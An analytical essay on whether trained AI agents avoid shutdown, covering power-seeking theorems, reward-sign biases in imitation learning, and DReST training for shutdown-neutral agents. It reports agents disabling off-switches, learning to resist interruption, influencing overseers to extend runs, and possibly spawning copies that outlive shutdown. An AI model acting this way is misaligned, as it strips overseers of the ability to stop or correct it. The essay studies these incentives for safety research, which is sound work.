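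The two positions are easier to compare if we separate the chance that a designer fails to choose a reward function that accepts shutdown from the chance that a randomly chosen one favors avoiding it. Suppose the designer succeeds 95 percent of the time and otherwise picks a random version of Thorstad's eight rewards, which has a 72 percent chance of making the agent strictly prefer to avoid shutdown. The overall chance of that preference is then 5 percent of 72 percent, or 3.6 percent. In an environment with thousands of places to end up, the 72 percent might rise to nearly 100, but the overall chance would still be at most 5 percent. The theorems help estimate only the 72 percent. A 5 percent chance could still be alarming if the agent were powerful enough, which is why Tarsney regards a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent as more than enough to worry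 about.

Real mistakes also don't look much like shuffles. A designer of a coffee robot might forget to penalize spilled milk or reward the robot for holding a cup instead of delivering it, but is unlikely to reward it for standing in one particular corner of the hallway. Some mistakes are much more common than others, such as leaving the value of terminal states at the software default of zero. When all the other rewards are positive, that default always gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, not just in most cases, and a designer can find the problem by checking one number.

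## Minimizers and shortest-path tasks under the theorems

The power-seeking theorems count versions of a reward function in which the rewards are shuffled among states, including the off state. A designer who always gives the off state a reward of zero rules out most of those versions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorems to many agents that don't maximize reward, including agents that minimize it. It also states a condition for which shuffled versions count, and some shortest-path tasks don't meet it.

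### Retargetable decision rules

Their main example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either an apple or a cherry. A utility function gives the three endings the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible utility functions.

A maximizer picks the ending with the highest value, so Pac-Man dies only in the two versions where the ghost is worth 10. In each of these, swapping the ghost's value with the apple's or the cherry's makes Pac-Man survive. These swaps produce each of the other four versions once.

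Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule "retargetable" when shuffling its parameter can redirect its choice in this way. Write *A* for a small set of outcomes, such as death, and *B* for a larger set, such as the two fruits. The parameter θ is whatever the designer can vary, here the utility function, and Θ is the class of parameters the designer might use. A parameter favors *A* if it makes the agent more likely to end up in *A* than in *B*. The rule is retargetable *n* times over, from *A* to *B*, if there are *n* shuffles that meet three conditions for every θ that favors *A*:

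1. Each shuffle turns θ into a parameter that favors *B*.
2. Each shuffled parameter is still in Θ.
3. Two different shuffles never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different ones.

Their Theorem 3.6 then states that, among the shuffled versions of any parameter that lie in Θ,

$$\#\{\text{versions favoring } B\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\text{versions favoring } A\}.$$

The proof works by counting. Each version that favors *A* yields *n* versions that favor *B*, and the third condition ensures that none of these is counted twice. In the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2.

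The original theorems showed only that at least as many versions favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. Turner and colleagues conjectured that if going right led to 500 times as many options as going left, going right would be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli prove a form of this conjecture that requires the larger set to contain 500 copies of the smaller one.

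The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function. In another of the paper's examples, it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 but survives for the other five. A program that always walks into the ghost isn't retargetable, because no setting changes what it does.

### Four ways to choose an ending

Turner and Tadepalli compare four decision rules on the six versions. The maximizer picks the ending with the highest value, and the minimizer picks the one with the lowest. A Boltzmann chooser picks each ending with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, so it is about 150 times as likely to pick an ending worth 10 as one worth 5. A satisficer picks at random among the endings worth at least 3. The table gives each rule's chance of keeping Pac-Man alive. Each row covers two versions, since swapping the two fruits doesn't affect survival.

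| Value of the ghost | Values of the fruits | Maximizer | Minimizer | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 5 | 100% | 0% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 5 and 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |

The maximizer, the minimizer and the Boltzmann chooser all favor survival in four of the six versions. Turner and Tadepalli give the same fraction for the satisficer, but by their own figures it favors survival in only two. In the other four, the ghost and one of the fruits are both good enough, so the satisficer is equally likely to live or die. The theorem still holds, because the satisficer never favors death.

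However, the satisficer's average chance of survival over the six versions is two-thirds. Any rule that always picks an ending based only on the values has this average, because the shuffling gives each ending every value equally often.

The theorem also covers other rules, such as drawing a few options at random and keeping the best. More generally, Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided that the larger set contains enough copies of the smaller one and the designer could use any utility function.

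These agents choose among outcomes, so they need the skill to bring about the one they choose. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. In Pac-Man, a player who pressed random buttons would probably die early, but one who picked a random final state from the whole game, and could get there, would usually have to survive the first level.

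### Why minimizing gives the same count

The argument for minimizers is short. Minimizing a function *u* is the same as maximizing −*u*. Shuffling the values and then changing their signs also gives the same result as doing these steps in the opposite order. Writing φ for a shuffle,

$$-(\varphi \cdot u) = \varphi \cdot (-u).$$

So a minimizer makes the same choices over all the shuffled versions of *u* as a maximizer would make over all the shuffled versions of −*u*. The theorem for maximizers applies to every utility function, including −*u*, so the minimizer has the same tendency to survive. Turner and Tadepalli point out that an agent that minimizes its average reward in Pac-Man will also tend to stay alive.

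The two agents can still act differently in a particular version. When the ghost is worth 10, the maximizer dies and the minimizer lives, and when the ghost is worth 0, the reverse happens. When the ghost is worth 5, both live.

LeCun's lower bound on costs doesn't change this. If no cost is below zero, that remains true however the costs are permuted, so a class that contains all such cost functions meets the second condition. A minimizer with costs of 0, 5 and 10 still survives in four of the six permutations. For the theorem not to apply, the designer has to choose which state gets the zero cost.

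### Fixing the cost of being off

Suppose a robot can settle in any of three states: off, in a workshop, or in a warehouse. At every step it incurs the cost of its state, and it minimizes its average cost. The designer treats shutdown as an exit, so being off always has a cost of 0 and every other state has a positive cost.

One cost function of this kind is 0 for off, 1 for the workshop and 2 for the warehouse. These are its six shuffled versions:

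| Off | Workshop | Warehouse | Would this designer use it? | The robot settles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | yes | off |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | yes | off |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | no | the workshop |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | no | the workshop |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | no | the warehouse |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | no | the warehouse |

The robot avoids shutdown in four of the six versions, as the theorem for minimizers predicts. But the designer would use only the first two, and in both the robot prefers to be off. Swapping the costs of off and the workshop in the first row makes the robot avoid shutdown, so the swap meets the theorem's first condition. The swap also makes being off cost 1 and the workshop cost nothing, which puts the cost function outside the designer's class. This violates the second condition, so the theorem doesn't apply.

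Adding more states wouldn't make the theorem apply. With 1,000 states, the designer could shuffle the other 999 costs in any way, and the off state would still have the lowest cost.

When being off receives the software's default reward of zero and all other rewards are positive, the same condition fails, but the robot always avoids shutdown. Both results also hold for a class of cost functions that always assign 3 to being off and 1 or 2 to the other states.

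The result is less clear if the other states can be better or worse than being off. Suppose being off has a reward of 0, and each other state is independently and equally likely to have a positive or negative reward. Being off is then best only if all the others are negative, which has a 1 in 4 chance with two other states and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. So a robot that can shut down without penalty will accept shutdown only if the designer gives every alternative a negative reward, because a single state with a lasting positive reward gives it a reason to stay on.

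In Turner and Tadepalli's example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about exploring a temple, the reward is the sum of fixed values for the items the player holds at the end, so finishing with nothing also always scores zero. In the first room, the player can finish with nothing or with a key. By exploring three more rooms, the player can also finish with a sword or with both items.

Turner and Tadepalli assume each item has a positive value, so the player does best by leaving the first room and finishing with both the key and the sword. If each item had a negative value, finishing with nothing would be best, and the player would have no reason to leave. Swapping the two items' values doesn't change either result, because an empty inventory scores zero whatever the items are worth.

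### Letting the goal move

Someone who expects shortest-path agents to avoid shutdown could reply that this treats the wrong thing as variable. People who give an agent a job usually change where the goal is, and the costs follow from that. Suppose the goal costs 0 per step and every other state costs 1. With the same three states, the possible cost functions are then

- 0 for off, 1 for the workshop and 1 for the warehouse, if the goal is to be off
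- 1 for off, 0 for the workshop and 1 for the warehouse, if the goal is the workshop
- 1 for off, 1 for the workshop and 0 for the warehouse, if the goal is the warehouse.

Shuffling any of these goals gives another goal in the class, so the class meets the second condition. The robot avoids shutdown in two of the three cases. More generally, if there are *N* possible goals and one is to be off, the robot avoids shutdown for the other *N* − 1. The rule is then retargetable *N* − 1 times, because we can swap the goal of being off with each of the others.

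This is a good reply, but it also changes the penalty for being off. When the goal is the workshop, a robot that is off gets a penalty of 1 per step, because the job is unfinished. The designer who made shutdown penalty-free would have given it none. If we move the goal around but keep shutdown penalty-free, the robot never has a reason to avoid shutdown, because the total penalty for reaching the goal can't be less than zero. So the result depends on whether being off counts as finishing when the goal is somewhere else.

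A one-time penalty for being off gives a result in between. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals other than being off, at distances of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000 steps. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and being off carries a single penalty of 300. The robot avoids shutdown if the goal is fewer than 300 steps away, which is true of 299 goals. It is indifferent at exactly 300 steps, and it prefers shutdown for the other 700. Under the *N* − 1 count, it would avoid shutdown for all 1,000, but that count holds only if the total step penalty for reaching each goal is less than the penalty for being off.

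In *Montezuma's Revenge*, too, the result reverses depending on what the designer varies. The player can start by moving up, down, left or right, or by jumping, and Turner and Tadepalli suppose that every first action except down leads to death. If the designer varies the reward for the first action itself, most versions favor one of the other four actions, and the player dies. Most versions favor going down and staying alive if the designer instead varies the reward for where the player ends up. Turner and Tadepalli think that agents of the first kind are less of a concern, but also less useful.

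### How people assign tasks

In Tarsney's description of a language agent, a user states the objective in ordinary language, a language model makes a plan, and the surrounding program carries out the plan and updates it as feedback comes in. The user can change the objective with every request, without any change to the developer's training or code. This is close to the case in which the goal moves. An agent can't fix a bug while it is off, and few people ask an agent to turn itself off. If the agent's objective is only to do what the request describes, most requests give it some reason to stay on until it has finished.

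Training in a simulator can be closer to the case where the agent can exit without penalty. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a penalty of 1 per step and the software gives every ending a value of zero. A fatal trap then stops the penalties just as the exit does, so the agent will prefer the trap whenever it is closer than the exit. This remains true if the exit's location changes from one maze to the next.

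Moving the goal also partly answers Thorstad's objection, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, that we learn little about a real agent from shuffled values. The objection is strong against shuffling the rewards of arbitrary states, but weaker when the shuffled parameter is the user's request, because users do give the same system many different goals. However, we could also check what score being off gets under each request, and the theorem saves us that work only when we don't already know the result.

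Tarsney's random utility functions represent this kind of ignorance by ruling out no utility function in advance. That is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals, but not for a developer who has set the score the agent gets for being off.

Training also narrows the set of goals an agent could have. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers only goals consistent with the training rewards, and still proves that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. A developer who has already assigned rewards to shutdown during training may have ruled out many of the goals that would lead an agent to avoid it.

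Turner and Tadepalli expect retargetability to increase as training methods improve, because a useful method should be able to train an agent for many different tasks. They compare two algorithms on *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so a designer can't redirect it to other rooms by changing the items' values. Go-Explore, from 2021, explores much better and is probably retargetable. The comparison makes their expectation plausible, but they present it as speculation. Their expectation also concerns what a training method can teach an agent to do, and a more capable agent that gets a free exit would be better at finding that exit.

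Thorstad gives a reason to doubt that a language model's objective is just the user's request. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. GPT-4o said it would not, because its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

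If a model weighs a request against other things in this way, it might also score being turned off by its user as an acceptable end to a task. But this is weak evidence, since a model may answer a hypothetical question one way and behave differently when carrying out a task.

### Whether satisficing helps

In the Pac-Man example, a satisficer, which accepts any good enough result, has the same average chance of survival as a maximizer, which insists on the best. The example therefore gives little support to the idea that satisficers are safer. The threshold only changes how the chance of survival is spread over the six versions. With a threshold of 7, the satisficer accepts only the ending worth 10 and behaves like the maximizer. With a threshold of 0, it accepts all three endings and has a two-thirds chance of surviving in every version.

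Satisficing can make an agent less likely to shut down. When being off costs 0, the workshop costs 1 and the warehouse costs 2, a minimizer always chooses to be off. A satisficer that accepts any cost up to 1 chooses at random between being off and staying in the workshop, so it shuts down half the time.

If shutdown would leave a task unfinished, satisficing can remove the need to disable the off-switch. Suppose one plan leaves the switch alone and succeeds 90 percent of the time, because people press the switch the other 10 percent. Nine other plans disable the switch and succeed 99 percent of the time. A maximizer picks one of those nine. A satisficer that needs only an 85 percent chance of success could pick the first plan, but if it chooses at random among all ten, it disables the switch 90 percent of the time. If it needs a 95 percent chance of success, it always disables the switch.

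The designer could improve on this by making the agent choose the least disruptive of the acceptable plans. The agent would then leave the switch alone whenever the threshold was 90 percent or lower. Turner and Tadepalli's result for satisficers doesn't cover this agent, because it no longer chooses at random and its choice depends on more than expected utility. But someone has to define "disruptive" well enough to rank the plans.

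Another approach starts with the plans people would normally use. A quantilizer gives every plan an initial probability, ranks the plans by expected utility, and draws one from the top fraction *q* of the total probability. Turner and Tadepalli show that quantilizers have the same tendency as the other agents, but they assume that every plan starts with the same probability.

Suppose instead that the plan that leaves the switch alone starts with a probability of 99 percent, and the nine others share the remaining 1 percent. If *q* is 50 percent, the top half of the probability contains all of that 1 percent, so the agent disables the switch 2 percent of the time. If *q* is 10 percent, it does so 10 percent of the time. A smaller *q* makes the agent better at its job, but at 1 percent it always disables the switch.

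## Experiments that change the objective

The formulas and counts so far describe optimal policies, which training may not produce. A direct check is to hold the environment fixed, train agents on different objectives, and see whether their behavior changes as predicted. Researchers have done this in imitation learning, where the value assigned to stopping had been overlooked and was distorting results, and in work on shutdown, for which they designed a new objective.

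### Three rewards for copying an expert

In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward that a designer wrote. One common method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains the agent alongside a second program, the discriminator, which estimates the probability *D* that a given state and action came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with *D*, so the agent gets more reward by acting like the expert.

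Researchers have used several formulas for this reward:

| Reward | Sign | Value at *D* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − *D*) | always positive | 0.69 |
| log *D* | always negative | −0.69 |
| log *D* − log(1 − *D*) | either ("neutral") | 0 |

All three rank the actions in any single state in the same order. But GAIL programs usually leave the value of stopping at zero, so a positive reward should make an agent prolong its runs (survival bias), and a negative reward should make it end them early (termination bias).

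Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A learner that goes back to the first state once before finishing gets almost no reward for the step back, which the expert never takes, but it then earns the reward for the first move again. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is about 2.44 for the detour and about 1.78 for the expert's route, so a reward meant to encourage imitation favors departing from the expert's behavior.

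Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show when an agent earns more by never finishing its task. Suppose an ideal discriminator gives 1 for every expert action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal earns 1 by finishing. If it instead alternates forever between a wrong move and a right one, it earns a discounted total of γ/(1−γ²), or about 50 at γ = 0.99. This loop beats finishing whenever γ is above 0.618. If each wrong move earns −1 instead of 0, as it could under the neutral formula, the loop is worth about −0.5 and the agent finishes.

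### What the imitators learned

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much of an agent's success came from the sign of its reward alone. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so it gave no information about the expert, and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it gets into a bad pose. The agent received the same positive reward at every step, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. On tasks that a robot arm should finish quickly, the positive reward formula failed completely, even with a trained discriminator and 600 human demonstrations.

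Jena and colleagues compared the formulas on five small grid tasks. In two of them, the run ends early only if the agent succeeds. In the other three, it can also end early if the agent fails, for example by opening the wrong door or touching lava. The table gives the success rates, including those for Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy, which is to learn a reward for the stopped state.

| Task | Can end in failure? | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Learned stopping reward |
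|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross an empty room | no | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | no | 0% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Open the red door out of four | yes | 0% | 93% | 97% | 26% |
| Open a red door, then a blue one | yes | 0% | 83% | 91% | 70% |
| Reach a goal past lava | yes | 0% | 85% | 97% | 76% |

Agents with positive rewards ran until the time limit in every task. In the four-door task, agents with negative rewards finished sooner on average than those with neutral rewards but chose the right door less often.

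When a run can end in several ways, the paper's figures show a milder effect from negative rewards than the failure its text describes. Each rate comes from 60 test runs, 20 for each of three training seeds, so the gap between 93 and 97 percent is about two runs. The expert's runs took about 10 steps. Survival bias was far stronger than termination bias, probably because an agent could avoid only a few penalties by ending early but could collect positive rewards until the time limit.

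Termination bias was clearer when Jena and colleagues fixed the discriminator so that the agent received the same penalty at every step. The agent still crossed the empty room every time, because crossing it both completed the task and ended the run. In the task with a red and a blue door, where opening the blue door ends the run, the agent never succeeded.

The learned stopping reward did worst in the four-door task. It is attached to a single stopped state, so an agent may learn that ending a run is good without learning which ending is good. Slow training may also have contributed, since Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method. The result suggests that an agent learning the value of shutdown from demonstrations may come to value being stopped for any reason if every demonstration ends in success.

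The neutral formula doesn't remove the dependence on the stopping value either. Kostrikov and colleagues note that early in training the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's, so *D* is low and most rewards are negative. The agent then tends to end its runs early, which is harmful in tasks like Hopper where it should keep going. Jena and colleagues tested only tasks that should end. As the agent improves and *D* approaches 0.5, the neutral reward approaches zero, which is also what the agent receives after being stopped.

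*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned this problem into two diagnostic tests. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or end the run by entering a third. The true reward for every step is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the run. The imitation program doesn't receive these rewards and has to infer what to do from an expert.

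Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behavior on EarlyTerm−. A third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. An engineer therefore can't tell from the name GAIL which way an agent will be biased. Someone who tested only on walking robots could also mistake an agent's survival bias for skill.

These experiments confirm that where zero falls on the reward scale can determine whether trained agents finish or carry on. The agents prolonged their runs by going around in circles. Nobody was trying to stop them, so the experiments don't show agents resisting anyone.

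### Preferences between runs of the same length

The agents described earlier, which choose at random between shorter and longer runs, come from a proposal by Thornley to remove the incentive to hasten or delay shutdown. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) state the condition in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They call it Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one complete run. The agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

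In these experiments, an agent counts as preferring one run to another if it always chooses the first, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Lacking a preference between two runs is different from rating them as equally good. Suppose an agent prefers a short run with 2 coins to a short run with 1 coin. If it rated both as equal to some long run, it would have to rate them as equal to each other, which contradicts the preference. A POST agent therefore has separate rankings for short and long runs, with no common scale. No utility function can represent such preferences, so maximizing a total, discounted or average reward can't produce them by itself. They also violate a premise of Thornley's theorem about patience, that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them.

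Thornley and colleagues reject designing an agent to always choose the shorter run, because such an agent might accept losses to hasten its own shutdown, and it could get itself shut down by behaving badly on purpose.

### A reward that falls with repetition

To train POST agents, Thornley and colleagues use a reward called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through a series of runs in the same environment, and each run's reward depends on how often it has already chosen that length. For collecting a coin of value *c*, the reward is

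$$\lambda^{\,N-(i-1)/k}\times\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here *i* is the run's position in the series, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *N* is the number of earlier runs with the same length. If the agent had used all lengths equally, each would have come up (*i* − 1)/*k* times, so the exponent measures how much the agent has overused this length. Because λ is between 0 and 1, overuse shrinks the reward. Dividing by *m*, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, gives the best run of every length the same reward before the adjustment for overuse.

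In the paper's main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach in a short run is worth 2, and the best in a long run is worth 3, so an ordinary reward favors pressing the button in every run.

Under DReST with λ = 0.9, a long first run earns 1. A second long run would then earn 0.95, while a short run would earn 1.05. Over 64 runs, always choosing the long run earns a total of about 19, while choosing by a fair coin toss earns an average total of about 67.

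A planner could do better still by taking 32 long runs and then 32 short ones, for a total of about 102. The agent can't follow this plan because nothing it observes shows which run it is in. This is essential to the design. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any series of more than one run, the best policy chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible given that length. An agent that could remember earlier runs might learn a schedule instead of choosing randomly.

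They measure the two halves of this behavior separately. "Usefulness" is the expected share of available coins that the agent collects, counting only coins it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. "Neutrality" is the entropy of its choice of length. Writing *p*ₗ for the probability of a run of length *l*, this is

$$-\sum_{l} p_l \log_2 p_l,$$

which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses equally between two.

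### Results in gridworlds and language models

Thornley and colleagues trained 10 agents with DReST and 10 with an ordinary reward in the example gridworld, for 131,072 runs each. They used REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, because standard algorithms that learn the value of each action can't learn to choose at random.

The DReST agents reached a neutrality of 0.99. The ordinary agents reached only 0.20, which corresponds to choosing one length about 97 percent of the time. The DReST agents were slightly less useful, scoring 0.90 compared with 0.94, and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

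The learning algorithm can affect shutdown behavior too. Thornley and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Leike and colleagues used two algorithms to train agents in a gridworld where they could be interrupted. Agents trained with Rainbow, which estimates the value of actions, allowed the interruption, while agents trained with A2C, which adjusts a policy, learned to resist it. Both faced the same task, so the written objective alone can't explain the difference.

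In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended DReST to neural networks and tested them in gridworlds not used in training. They trained with A2C and a related algorithm, PPO, for 100 million steps each. In a later write-up under the same title, they also fine-tuned two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt offered two short runs and two long runs, with one better than the other in each pair. The test prompts came from kinds of task that were absent from training.

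| Agents | Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, new gridworlds | ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| | DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new gridworlds | ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| | DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, new prompts | before DReST | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| | after DReST | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama, new prompts | before DReST | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| | after DReST | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gain in usefulness in new gridworlds surprised the researchers. Ordinary agents were more useful in the training gridworlds. The researchers suspect that choosing at random keeps an agent from overfitting to them.

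These results show that training can produce the intended pattern of choices, at least in simple settings. But an agent that chooses at random between run lengths won't necessarily leave its off-switch alone.

### From random choice to leaving the switch alone

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained to choose at random between long and short runs need not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. They say that outside the gridworld an agent rarely chooses a length outright. It chooses between actions that make different lengths more or less likely, and resisting shutdown usually means giving something up.

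Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that people will switch the robot off at step 100, and otherwise it runs until step 1,000. It makes 1 unit per step and has no machines to acquire. It can spend 10 steps interfering with the switch, which lowers that chance to 10 percent. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected output of 550 units, and interfering gives 900, so a robot that maximizes expected output interferes. But interfering reduces output from 100 to 90 units if the run is short and from 1,000 to 990 if it is long. A robot that compares only runs of the same length therefore has no reason to interfere, because it loses 10 units either way.

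The general argument has three premises:

1. If an agent has no preference between two outcomes, it would rather not pay to shift probability from one to the other.
2. It never chooses an option when it prefers another one that is available.
3. For every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that could lead to the same run lengths, is at least as good at each length, and is better at one or more.

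Thornley and colleagues support the first premise by comparing an agent that violates it to someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect training to remove such wasteful behavior from capable agents, but they call the full argument "somewhat speculative".

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that an agent satisfying POST and some further conditions maximizes expected utility while treating the probability of each run length as fixed. The agent therefore acts like the earlier robot whose switch people press with a probability it can't influence. That robot gives up nothing to protect itself, but it can still gain by acquiring machines. The proposal thus addresses resistance to shutdown but leaves the incentive to acquire resources in place.

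The third premise fails when resisting shutdown gains the robot more than it uses up. Suppose the robot can take over a machine in one step, which also disables the off-switch as a side effect. Its output rises from 100 units to 198 in a short run and from 1,000 to 1,998 in a long one. A robot with same-length preferences would take the machine, even though it doesn't value the longer run.

The language-model study tested the prediction about accepting a lower score at every run length, using 500 prompts unlike those in training. In each prompt, the model could make longer runs more likely, which raised its expected score but lowered its score at any given length. Interfering with the switch has the same effects on the robot's score.

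| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The probabilities fell below one half, so the models weren't just choosing more randomly. This is good evidence that the training carried over to a new kind of choice. But a fully neutral agent would have a probability of zero. If Qwen sampled its answers with these probabilities, it would have about a 97 percent chance of influencing shutdown at least once in 10 independent choices of this kind. The second row is reassuring only if the system always takes its most likely action.

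Further prompts varied how influencing shutdown affected the score. When it left the score at each length unchanged, the trained Qwen was close to indifferent. When it improved the score at each length, Qwen favored it. Both results fit the theory, and they also show that a neutral agent may extend its life when doing so does not lower its score at any length. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even in these cases, which means it learned a different rule from the one the researchers intended. Its reluctance may seem safer, but nobody knows how far that rule extends.

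In an earlier test on a smaller Llama model, Cullen and colleagues described the threat more explicitly. The model could influence a human overseer to get a longer run and a higher expected reward. It did so on 91 percent of 100 prompts with ordinary training and 47 percent with DReST.

### What the usefulness score leaves out

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that these agents pass up valuable longer runs, and the usefulness score researchers give them does not measure that loss. In the example gridworld, an agent that chooses the short or long run with equal probability collects 2.5 on average, while an ordinary agent, which always chooses the long run, collects 3. Both have a usefulness of 1, because each collects everything available in the length it chose. If the coin in the long run were worth 300, the averages would be 151 and 300, and both scores would still be 1. With two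 equally likely lengths, the loss is always less than half of what the ordinary agent collects, but with 10 it could approach nine-tenths.

Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay, so you shouldn't pay. The argument leaves out the fact that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores the effect of its actions on how long it runs.

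Thornley and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that rewarding total coins would teach the agent to prefer longer runs, which they want to avoid. They expect a deployed agent to be useful in the ordinary sense too, because it would still work well in whatever time it had. A discount factor could also make it prefer to finish tasks sooner. They have not yet tested whether the agent would be useful in this ordinary sense.

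The reply works best when the agent shouldn't influence how long it runs, as when people decide when to stop a coding assistant. It is less convincing when staying operational is part of the job. If a breakdown counts as shutdown, a neutral robot won't spend 10 steps on maintenance that would only extend its run. Designers could try to define shutdown to cover people pressing the switch but not breakdowns. They would then have to train the agent to respect that distinction, which is harder to observe than the length of a run.

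DReST also needs an estimate of *m*, the most an agent could achieve in a run of each length, which designers may not know for complicated tasks. Thornley and colleagues tested training without this estimate by leaving out the division by *m* and making one length's coin worth from a hundredth to 100 times the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than 10 times the other. A neutrality of 0.5 is a weak standard, since an agent can meet it while choosing one length 89 percent of the time. They reply that this is random enough, because an agent that tosses a biased coin still has no good reason to accept a loss to bias it further. They could also lower λ to penalize repetition more heavily.

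### Misaligned agents and their copies

Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a second line of defense, for an agent that has learned the wrong goals. One objection is that training might fail to instill neutrality for the same reasons it failed to instill the right goals. They answer that neutrality is simpler than human values and easier to reward accurately, since anyone can observe how long a run lasts. The results on new gridworlds and prompts give this some support, but none of the experiments tested whether the same training instills neutrality more reliably than good goals.

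An agent could also create other agents that keep working after people shut it down. In a discussion of the language-model study, Thornley conceded that POST doesn't rule this out, because creating a subagent might help at every run length. He offered two reasons for optimism. First, exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and removing a copy's neutrality without damaging its abilities would probably take further training. Second, a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide the copies to avoid an early shutdown, so people would have a better chance of noticing them. Neither reason covers an agent that starts an ordinary program to carry on its work, or one that can hide its copies without giving anything up.

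The language models in these studies chose from lists of options with stated scores and probabilities. An agent working on a computer has to notice for itself that an action would affect its shutdown, and work out what it would give up by taking that action. Cullen and colleagues plan to test DReST in environments where agents operate software and use a command line, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any agent's run into a shutdown test.

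## Language-model agents facing shutdown and bounded goals

Cullen and colleagues gave language models a reward that depended on how long each run lasted, whereas developers mostly reward agents for completing tasks. How such an agent responds when someone tells it to stop depends partly on its training objective and partly on what it learned from that objective, which may differ from the objective itself.

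### One reward at the end of an episode

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on what trained models might come to pursue, describes a single reward at the end of each episode as standard practice for language models. An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, such as one attempt to fix a bug. Suppose a grader, the automated process that scores the attempt, gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Without discounting, the score of a policy from state *s* is then

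$$V^{\pi}(s) = \Pr{}_{\pi}(\text{pass} \mid s).$$

This is a plain sum of rewards over a finite episode. It can't exceed 1, and nothing that happens afterward adds to it.

If unsubmitted work counts as a fail, an agent stopped before it submits loses its whole chance of passing. Suppose the agent must get all ten parts of a task right, and has a 90 percent chance on each. Its chance of passing is about 35 percent at the start, 90 percent once it has got nine parts right, and almost 100 percent when all ten are right but not yet submitted. The agent therefore loses more from a stop as it gets closer to submitting, but a stop after submission loses it nothing. A shortest-path agent with a fixed penalty for being off shows the same pattern.

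A per-step penalty can reverse the incentive early in the task. If the developer subtracts 0.001 per step and the task takes 500 steps, the agent's expected score at the start is 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, so it does better by being shut down. With one part and 50 steps left, its expected score is 0.85, so it has an incentive to resist shutdown.

### What training selects

These figures describe an agent that maximizes the score. Training makes the actions that came before a high reward more likely, but it doesn't build the formula into the agent. Alexander Turner, the first author of the original power-seeking theorems, has argued that trained policies don't optimize reward, and *The Veto Variable* treats this as a caution against applying the theorems to trained systems.

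In a well-known example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

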